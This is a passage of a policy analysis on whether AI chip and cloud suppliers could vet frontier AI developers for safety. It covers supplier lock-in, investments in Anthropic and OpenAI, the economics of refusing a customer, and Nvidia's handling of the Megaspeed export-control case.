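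The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent their chips, but partly from companies with a financial interest in their success. Heim and colleagues point to Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and warn that both the cloud provider and the developer could gain from a false report.

One proposal is to treat a company that uses its own chips as a cloud provider with one customer, and to support this with whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and perhaps licenses for the operators of large data centers. These measures could work, but the government would then have to do most of the checking. Chip sellers could not easily do it instead, because Google designs its own chips.

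### Thresholds and better methods

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, because they find more efficient ways to train. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models. Heim and colleagues expected a threshold of 10^26 operations to capture the generation after GPT-4. But Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took only 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10^24, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

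Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency gains also help the largest developers. A developer with more compute can use the same improved methods to build a better model, so the most capable models should still come from the few companies with the most chips. If new dangers appear first in those models, vetting their developers gives society some time to prepare before others catch up. Vetting does not stop the same abilities from spreading later, especially if a developer publishes its model's weights.

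Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve, but this would weaken the answer to the privacy objection, because that answer assumes that only a few rich companies face checks. At 2024 prices, renting enough H100s to perform 10^24 operations would cost less than $2 million, which universities and small companies can afford.

Some specialized models need even less computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Biden's order set a separate threshold at that level for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a weapon. A cloud provider would have trouble applying this threshold, since it usually cannot see what data a customer is using and would have to rely on what the customer reports.

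## Can a supplier afford to turn a frontier developer away?

A supplier that vets developers for safety must be willing to lose a customer. In 2026 that should have been fairly cheap, because demand for chips exceeded supply. But for the largest suppliers, a refusal could cost far more than a lost sale, because they had signed contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of them had bought shares in one or both.

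### How suppliers divide scarce chips

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), finance chief Colette Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next financial year. Nvidia expected to grow only about 70% because it could not get enough parts, and it expected the shortage to last at least until January 2028. Data center space is scarce too. Huang said on the call that companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Chip rental prices have risen as a result. Bhagat reports in *NVIDIA's AI Cloud Revenues Nearly Triple* that renting a B300 costs over 60% more than when the chip came out.

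Huang explained how Nvidia divides its chips in Patel's *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026. Nvidia and its customers first agree on forecasts. A customer then places a purchase order, and Nvidia fills orders first in, first out, though it may skip a customer whose data center isn't ready. Huang said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because he wants customers to be able to rely on a quoted price. (Nvidia has since announced price increases for early 2027, when it expects memory to cost even more.)

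On this account, any lawful customer with money and a finished building gets chips, whatever it plans to do with them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe this, as he wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Huang himself said later in the interview that Nvidia makes sure American labs get the first chance to buy its newest products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers with official partner status also get preferred access to chips. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* says Huang closely monitors how the chips are shared among clouds. Nvidia therefore seems to have considerable discretion, and it can use preferred access to influence whom the clouds serve, as with its reported 51% condition on Chinese business.

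Cloud capacity goes mainly to customers that commit early. A frontier developer usually signs a take-or-pay contract, under which it owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. CoreWeave's committed customers also typically prepay 15% to 25% of a contract's value, according to its 2025 prospectus. Providers can borrow from banks against these contracts to build capacity. This system favors developers that can promise billions of dollars before they know how many users they will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a developer could go bankrupt if it misjudged its growth by one year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

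Smaller customers have trouble getting into these data centers because lenders usually want one large tenant for many years. Nvidia has started promising some neoclouds that it will pay for part of their capacity if nobody else rents it, in return for a share of their rental revenue above the guaranteed amount. According to Libnanews' *Nvidia*, Nvidia could owe up to $32 billion under its conditional agreements with such companies.

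Nvidia has a commercial reason to want many customers instead of a few very large ones. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, so they can replace some of Nvidia's products or threaten to, which smaller clouds, industrial companies and governments usually can't do. Huang told Patel that neoclouds such as CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), an automated summary of The Information's article, says Huang needs to preserve clouds that are loyal to Nvidia rather than to AMD or Google's TPUs.

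Obvious favoritism would be risky, though. Fortune (2024) noted during an earlier shortage that customers who suspect Nvidia of playing favorites may order more than they need or look for alternatives. If every buyer expects to receive half of what it orders and so orders twice what it needs, Nvidia cannot tell how much demand is real.

The shortage may have been less severe than Nvidia told investors. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that some major cloud providers had found Nvidia's products too expensive, while Nvidia faced an "avalanche" of wafers and memory it had ordered. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, relays the newspaper's account that Huang responded by financing smaller clouds that would buy the chips. Rising rents and record sales are more consistent with a real shortage. But if the Journal is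 right, some of the demand depends on Nvidia's own money, and Nvidia would find it harder to replace a large customer than its forecasts suggest.

### What ties a developer to its suppliers

Lock-in means depending so heavily on one supplier's products that switching is slow or expensive. The best-known example in AI is CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia has built over about 20 years for programming its chips. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and small programs called kernels carry out each step. Engineers tune kernels to a particular chip's memory and circuits. If a developer moves a model to another company's chips, engineers have to rewrite many of the kernels, and the model may run slowly until they have tuned them again.

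Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, argued that this matters less to frontier developers than to others, because they write their own kernels and OpenAI created Triton, a tool whose programs can run on several companies' chips. He also suggested that AI models will become good at writing kernels, because a kernel's correctness and speed are easy to measure. Huang answered that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of a developer's software, and that a developer who uses CUDA can run its models in every cloud. He conceded that switching is possible, but said it takes a lot of work.

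Both arguments are plausible, but for different customers. A start-up with 20 engineers can't spend months writing kernels, so CUDA probably decides which chips it uses. Anthropic, which runs its models on four companies' chips, clearly can do that work. In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave.

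Networking makes customers more dependent on Nvidia. The company sells racks in which its NVLink connections make 72 chips work almost like one, and it also sells the equipment that links the racks. A customer that has designed a building around these systems can't easily swap in AMD's chips. Nvidia can earn about $40 billion in revenue from one gigawatt of data center capacity with its newest generation of chips, up from about $18 billion with its 2022 generation, partly because it now sells much more than chips.

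Contracts probably lock in the largest developers more than software does. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic could leave a cloud provider, but it might have to keep paying for that provider's chips while also paying for their replacements.

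### What Google's and Amazon's chips change

Anthropic has built software that divides its work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports. If Nvidia stopped supplying it, Anthropic would lose capacity but could keep training and running models on the other chips. Other developers would need both engineers and chips to do the same, so it is unclear how quickly they could.

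Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend", and told Patel that it accounts for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. That is surely an exaggeration, since Google trains its own models on TPUs. He was more convincing about how Anthropic came to use these chips. He said Anthropic needed billions of dollars before ordinary investors would provide that much, and Google and Amazon supplied the money in return for its use of their chips. Huang said he had failed to understand this in time and would not repeat the mistake.

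A developer that moves from Nvidia to TPUs may only be exchanging one dependence for another. Nvidia sells to nearly every cloud, so an unhappy developer can take its CUDA software to another provider. Amazon and Google, which offer Trainium and TPUs, also sell competing models. However, TPUs are becoming easier to get from other companies. In one type of deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom, the chipmaker that works with Google on TPUs, backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and in October 2026 Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion.

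Anthropic is also trying to reduce its dependence on rivals through its Anthropic Direct plan. Outside companies will provide and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity itself, paying $125 billion over five years. Once Anthropic controls more of its own hardware, cloud providers will have less power over it, and so will any scheme that relies on them to check developers.

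### How much suppliers depend on developers

Nvidia's sales are concentrated among a few direct customers, but these may be server makers, so its accounts do not show how much it depends on any one developer. Three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia told investors that a single direct customer had accounted for 22% in the financial year that ended in January.

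A better measure is Nvidia's estimate that the main frontier developers will account for about 15% of its data center revenue this financial year, including chips they use through clouds. For the following year, Kress expects about a quarter of Nvidia's business to come from AI labs it supports with investments or guarantees. The forecasts from the August call give a rough idea of whether Nvidia could replace those labs. For every $100 Nvidia sells this year, customers want $200 of products next year and Nvidia can deliver $170. That leaves $30 of unmet demand to set against the roughly $42 that the supported labs will spend.

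Nvidia could therefore probably refuse any one of these labs and sell the chips to somebody else, but it couldn't refuse them all without losing sales. Kress used a similar argument to reassure investors about Nvidia's guarantees, saying that if a lab failed, Nvidia's products could "be redeployed to support other customers". But Nvidia might lose sales by refusing even one lab, because the labs' own orders make up part of the unmet demand.

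SpaceX depends much more on one developer. Anthropic supplied about 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Anthropic and Google together now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, so its cloud business has grown remarkably fast.

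Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more customers, but they earn money from Anthropic by renting it chips and by keeping a fee when they sell access to its Claude models through their clouds. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A cloud provider that dropped Anthropic would lose the rent and the fees, and some of its customers might move to another cloud to keep using Claude.

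### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Many of the suppliers also own part of the developers they serve. The table shows the main arrangements. The Anthropic figures come mainly from its October 2026 prospectus, as reported by Hindustan Times. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the Microsoft and Nvidia investments, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the SpaceX contract. The OpenAI figures come from the companies' own statements.

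| Supplier and developer | What the supplier has invested or promised | What the developer has agreed to buy | Does the supplier make rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | About $18 billion, and up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion of compute, May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes |
| Google and Anthropic | About $23 billion, and $20 billion more if Anthropic meets targets | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Yes |
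| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion (November 2025) | $44.9 billion | Yes |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10 billion (November 2025) | Mostly buys through clouds | Yes, open-weight models |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | No known investment | Up to $120.5 billion, May 2026 into 2029 | Yes |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | A stake of about 27% (October 2025) | A further $250 billion of cloud services | Yes |
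| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion (February 2026) | $38 billion (November 2025), then $100 billion more | Yes |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | About $30 billion | About 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, existing and planned | Yes, open-weight models |
| AMD and OpenAI | The right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares (October 2025) | 6 gigawatts of AMD systems | No frontier model |

Under its deal with AMD, OpenAI can earn AMD shares as it buys chips, so AMD is in effect offering it a discount.

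Nvidia's arrangement with OpenAI shows how much a refusal could cost. Nvidia's revenue from its two latest hardware generations is $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, so 12 gigawatts would bring in $300 billion to $480 billion over several years. Nvidia has also offered up to $105 billion of credit support for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. If Nvidia cut off OpenAI and OpenAI could no longer pay its bills, Nvidia might have to cover some of them while its shares in OpenAI lost value. Nvidia's stakes in private companies and infrastructure financiers grew from $22 billion in January 2026 to $99 billion in July, according to Hudson Labs.

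Critics call such deals circular, because the supplier's investment returns to it as revenue. Kress acknowledged the criticism but argued that the labs have real customers and will become some of the largest companies in history. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund is more worried. The fund fears that if AI earns less than investors expect, share prices will fall just as debts become harder to repay and promised revenue fails to arrive.

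Investing in a developer could in principle help a supplier insist on safety, since shareholders can ask questions that a supplier without shares can't. But it also gives the supplier a reason to overlook problems that would lower the value of its stake. Anthropic's prospectus lists the resulting conflicts of interest among the company's risks, and says that cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms and could favor their own models.

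Competition authorities have studied these partnerships without blocking them. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make switching more expensive and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

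Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 and 2025 that none of the three partnerships qualified for a merger investigation. It found that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for compute. This suggests that even a very large investor may not be able to dictate to a developer that has other suppliers.

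### What happens after one supplier refuses

Suppose a developer rents a million chips, and the provider of 250,000 of them ends its contract. If other providers have only 50,000 to spare, the developer loses a fifth of its compute at first. But the provider will probably rent the 250,000 chips to another company, which then needs fewer chips from elsewhere, and the developer can bid for the chips that company no longer needs. After some months, the developer may have recovered most of its compute, at a higher price.

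A single refusal therefore mainly causes delay and expense. It would do lasting damage only if the other suppliers also refused or had no capacity that the developer could obtain. During a shortage, a supplier loses less revenue by refusing, because another buyer is waiting. The refusal is also more effective, because the developer can't quickly find replacements. Some analysts expect a glut in 2027, which would reverse both effects.

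A chip designer faces an extra difficulty because a developer it refuses can rent the same chips from a cloud provider. Nvidia might be able to make cloud providers refuse too, since they depend on it for future chips and its main competitors would have trouble supplying enough to replace them. In PC Gamer's *'I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us'*, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the company has already secured the memory, wafers and other parts it needs, which leaves less for everyone else.

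SpaceX faces these forces as a cloud provider for Anthropic. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent chips in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. After the first three months, either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX wanted to be able to take the capacity back if it needed more for its own models. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move to other providers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or about two and a half to four months of rent.

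Anthropic has since rented much more compute from SpaceX, and its total payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, or $37 billion a year. Its minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year, although it will probably spend more. If the later SpaceX agreements have the same notice period, Anthropic gets a very large part of its compute from a competitor that can stop supplying it within three months, while a new data center takes years to build.

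The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could use this right to cancel the contract and offer a new one at two to three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). In Palihapitiya's scenario, the supplier threatens to refuse service to get more money. A supplier could use the same threat to demand safety tests, but it would make less profit than by raising the price.

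Anthropic has protected itself by using many suppliers. According to a draft of its prospectus quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud providers, Nscale and Lambda. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks having many suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than smaller labs have, but warns that contracted capacity is not always built and connected to power.

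Suppliers could agree to refuse the same developer so that it couldn't replace one of them with another. However, an agreement among competitors to boycott a customer may break antitrust law, and suppliers that sell models competing with the developer's would have trouble proving that they acted for safety. If the law required all suppliers to refuse, they wouldn't need such an agreement.

### Refusals that no law required

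Suppliers sometimes drop customers without a court or government order. In September 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without looking at the customer's data, and Smith said the review had supported parts of the Guardian's account.

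The case shows that a provider can enforce its own rules against a government customer, using the kind of records that safety vetting would use. But a single refusal may achieve little. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's data center within days of the first report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft acted only after press coverage and employee protests, and it kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The services it stopped were probably worth far less than a frontier developer's contract.

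Amazon made a similar decision in January 2021, when it stopped hosting Parler, a social network, because of posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about a month, then returned with a smaller hosting company. Parler needed only ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A frontier developer that lost access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips would have fewer alternative suppliers.

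Turning a customer away can cost a supplier very little. In April 2026, a landlord in Malaysia ended its contract with Megaspeed, which denies the smuggling allegations against it, and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. That is enough for about 60,000 H100s, assuming they use power at the same rate as OpenAI's fleet.

The clearest test of whether suppliers would abandon a frontier developer came in February 2026, when the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so they had a strong reason to cut Anthropic off.

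In March, all three cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Defense Department. Anthropic sued the government, and a California judge ruled in its favor, while a court in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case. Both sides have appealed. In April, with the litigation unresolved, Google and Broadcom agreed to supply Anthropic with more TPUs, and Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. SpaceX, another military contractor, signed its first agreement with Anthropic in May.

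The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, so the companies may have concluded that they could keep both customers. They also had a lot of money at stake. Their behavior suggests that a supplier with a large investment in a developer will look for a legal way to keep serving it, even when a powerful customer wants it to stop. To make providers cut off an unsafe developer, a regulator would need a clear order and the power to enforce it.

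There is no well-known case of a supplier refusing compute to a frontier developer because its models were unsafe. The closest example is a condition in SpaceX's deal with Anthropic. SpaceX can take back its chips if Anthropic's AI engages in actions that "harm humanity", according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk SpaceX Anthropic Deal*. Musk wrote that he had met senior people at Anthropic before the deal and that none had set off his "evil detector".

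This is a weak form of vetting. A meeting with executives is no substitute for testing a model, and "harm humanity" is so vague that the two companies could easily disagree about what it covers. SpaceX would also be judging a competitor. It can already end the contract for any reason with 90 days' notice, so the clause would mainly help it act faster in an emergency. Ending the contract would cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue until it found another tenant or used the chips for its own models.

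## Do suppliers look closely at profitable customers?

Cloud providers that serve OpenAI or Anthropic would lose billions of dollars by dropping them. Most other customers are easier to replace, so a supplier has less to lose by asking them difficult questions. But it still loses money whenever a check stops a sale. How carefully a supplier looks probably depends on the profit at stake, the likely penalty for a violation and the chance that anyone discovers it.

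### The arithmetic of a risky sale

An invented example shows how these three things interact. A customer orders $1 billion of chips, and the supplier suspects that they will end up in China. The supplier's margin is 70%, so it earns $700 million on the order. If investigators discover the diversion, the government fines the supplier twice the value of the order, or $2 billion. Looking only at the money, the sale pays on average as long as:

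chance of a fine × $2 billion < $700 million

The sale pays whenever the chance is below 35%, or below about 26% if the government also confiscates the $700 million.

The result changes when chips are scarce enough that another buyer will take them at the same price a month later. A supplier that refuses the suspicious customer then loses only a month's interest on $1 billion, about $7 million at 8% a year. The risky sale is worth making only if the chance of a fine is below about 0.3%. A supplier with a waiting list therefore loses little money by screening its customers strictly.

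The $2 billion fine in the example is the most that BIS could impose. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. In criminal cases, courts can add fines of up to $1 million per violation and send individuals to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which would hurt Nvidia far more than a fine.

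Actual penalties have varied widely relative to the sales. In 2023, the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, about 27% of their value. In 2025, Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay about $140 million in civil and criminal penalties, roughly three times the value of its sales to a Chinese military university (about $45 million).

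At Seagate's rate, the supplier in the example would pay about $270 million and still make $430 million, even if investigators caught it every time. Seagate lost money on its sales because hard drives earn much thinner margins than AI chips, and BIS estimated that the penalty was more than double Seagate's profit on them. A fine that deters a company with low margins may therefore not deter Nvidia. At Cadence's rate, the supplier would pay about $3.1 billion, so the sale would be profitable on average only if the chance of a penalty was below about 23%.

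Fines may be getting larger. In a joint statement with the Justice Department on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department reported an eighteen-fold increase in penalties compared with the Biden administration, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). But the statement gives no dollar figures, as RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) points out, so the new fines can't be compared with the value of the sales.

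Nobody knows the chance of a fine either. The two departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Suppliers profit from a sale within months, long before the end of these cases, which take years.

A scandal can cost a supplier market value as well as a fine. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* puts the fall in Nvidia's market value at $1.5 trillion, far more than any fine BIS could impose. Investors were also reacting to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and to new export rules, so only part of that loss reflects poor screening. Probably no one approving a sale in 2024 expected a loss this large.

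Resellers have more to gain from smuggling than Nvidia does. A rack of B300s costs about $600,000 on the international market, but one sold in China for about $2.8 million in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. The $2.2 million difference goes to the companies and people who move the rack, not to Nvidia. A reseller facing a fine of twice the Chinese price would still profit on average if the chance of paying it was below 39%, though the threat of prison might deter the people involved. Nvidia therefore has less to lose by being strict, while companies further down the supply chain, which know more about the final buyer, have a strong reason to ignore signs of smuggling.

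### How it can pay not to ask

Many export rules apply only if the seller knows of a forbidden use, so a supplier can benefit from staying ignorant. Suppose two suppliers sell to the same doubtful cloud company. One pays for an inspection, which costs very little compared with the order it puts at risk, and finds empty racks and a warehouse full of unopened boxes. It must then resolve its doubts, apply for a license or give up the sale. The other never visits, keeps selling, and can later say truthfully that it saw nothing wrong.

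The law is meant to remove this advantage. Its definition of knowledge covers facts that a company deliberately avoided learning, and under the November 2026 rule a data center's refusal to share its screening records counts against the supplier. Some license requirements don't depend on knowledge. If a chip needs a license for a particular country, BIS can fine a company that ships it there without one, even by mistake.

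It is still hard to prove that a company avoided learning the facts. In a large company, the sales staff may know the size of an order, the engineers may notice the boxes, and the lawyers may hear from investigators. If nobody combines these observations, each employee may have only a weak suspicion. Giving one person responsibility for compliance makes it easier for a supplier to act on warning signs, but also easier for the government to show that the supplier knew about them.

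Jensen Huang told the Senate in December that, in his view, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it "believed" was sending them on to China or would do so (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). The legal test is broader than Huang's wording, because a company can have knowledge without believing that diversion is taking place.

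### Megaspeed's purchases and the first warnings

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented case of a profitable customer that Nvidia may have checked too lightly. Eastland and Diaz describe it in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* as a former spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed and was its chief executive.

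Bloomberg concluded from trade records that Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. At the 70% margin in the example, Nvidia would have earned about $3.2 billion if it had received all the money, but some may have gone to server makers and resellers. The $4.6 billion equals only about 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, but Nvidia was a smaller company when it made the sales.

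NextShark adds that Megaspeed rented much of the equipment to Alibaba. Many lawyers thought a data center outside China could legally do this before November 2026, but BIS now argues that the chips often needed a license if a Chinese company was the main user. The separate smuggling allegation is that some of the hardware itself went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to the joint statement. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang told senators he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Nvidia did not stop selling to the company until June 2025. An investigation is a clear reason to check a customer more closely, especially one buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. It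 doesn't prove wrongdoing, though, and dropping every customer under investigation would punish some innocent ones.

In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list that month.

Huang said that before the ban, Nvidia had looked into its shipments to Megaspeed, and that Megaspeed blocked some of those efforts. He told the senators that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed was trying to keep it from seeing every box, according to The Korea Times. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then imposed the ban.

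If this is accurate, Nvidia did what the law requires of a supplier when a customer will not answer its questions. But the ban came only weeks after Commerce's request for records, which would have given any supplier reason to look again. The joint statement doesn't include Nvidia's reasons, so the company may have acted more because of the government's interest than because of its own inspections.

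It is also unclear how well the ban worked. According to RedState, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterward. He asked whether the ban covered two of its subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, which is unclear from the departments' statement. A ban that covered only the parent company would be easy to avoid, since the parent could order through a subsidiary or a reseller.

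### From the sales ban to the trade blacklist

Singapore's police questioned Alice Huang in the summer of 2025 and stopped her from leaving the country. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, to ask whether BIS was involved. The sources said it was not.

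RedState, a conservative news site, reports that Teter also contacted the Commerce investigators after they declined to meet him. It cites a New York Times report that the Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

Suppliers can have good reasons to contact investigators, such as offering evidence or checking whether a customer is safe to serve. But Nvidia also had an interest in the outcome, because evidence of smuggling could have led investigators to its own sales. Democratic lawmakers are examining whether Nvidia influenced the investigation, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

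On 13 October 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies, warning that Megaspeed might have used shell companies to send restricted technology to China. Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) also cites reports that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site tied to the company. Chips may stay boxed because a data center isn't ready or because the buyer plans to ship them elsewhere.

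A month later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. By then, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for five months. Huang's statement could still have been literally true, because a blocked inspection doesn't show where the chips went. But it reassured investors and the public more than Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed justified.

The Commerce Department did not act publicly for another year. On 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. The six included Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and denied that its unit had ever diverted restricted chips. BIS will normally refuse applications to supply any of the seven companies.

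Officials disagree about why listing Megaspeed took so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the company on the list for months and that the decision belonged to Commerce. He also criticized Nvidia, asking whether it knew its client and whether it had sold to "obviously pass-through shell companies". MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, sent the Commerce Department a letter blaming it for delaying despite repeated warnings. Until November 2026, a supplier that checked only the government's list would not have found Megaspeed on it.

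McGuire argues that even the listing is weak. BIS did not expressly apply the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, so he thinks chips made abroad could still reach it, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). This may matter less than he suggests, because the rule BIS announced on 16 November requires licenses for advanced chips going to non-American companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia's government has also said it will tell Malaysian data centers not to host or serve the seven companies.

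No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but had not charged the company by early December 2026. Megaspeed says that it obeys US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

Singapore police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had made false statements when buying servers, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. But they concluded that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and they issued her a stern warning. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues.

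Bloomberg has separately reported evidence of restricted Blackwell chips in a Chinese data center linked to Alice Huang, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. Even if correct, the report does not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied the chips or that Nvidia knew about them.

### Who was in charge of compliance at Nvidia?

In the first week of December 2026, House members questioned Huang and Teter about how Nvidia had checked Megaspeed. The interviews were private, so what is known about them comes mainly from the lawmakers, who were critical of Nvidia.

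Huang appeared first, on 1 December. He said he didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made, according to Business Today's *Nvidia legal chief says Jensen Huang weighed China role for Alice Huang*. He repeatedly said that Teter was responsible for export compliance, customer checks and the relationship with Megaspeed. He also acknowledged that some of Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China, which the company had denied for years.

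Teter contradicted him the next day. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, summarized Teter's answer as "Well, it really wasn't him" and concluded that Nvidia had "no real person in charge". Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Nvidia had probably kept the controls of a video game chip company. According to Cyprus Mail, Mast also said Teter knew a lot about Nvidia's customers and, in many cases, their ties to the Chinese government.

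Mast's comments suggest that Nvidia's problem was not simply a lack of information. Nvidia also already had employees working on export controls, in a National Security Team and a Global Trade Compliance Team that its board placed under a new oversight committee in November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia forms board committee to oversee national security, export controls*. If the lawmakers' accounts are right, Nvidia had people who could investigate a customer, but Huang said that Teter was responsible for the result, and Teter said that he was not.

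Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. He said he learned of the June 2025 ban only "sometime later", could not recall when, and had learned the details of Teter's decision only that week. CBS News reports that he said Teter told him about the ban in 2025. That is consistent with this account but does not establish whether he knew before his "no diversion" interview that November.

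After Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying, he said that his statements had been truthful and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

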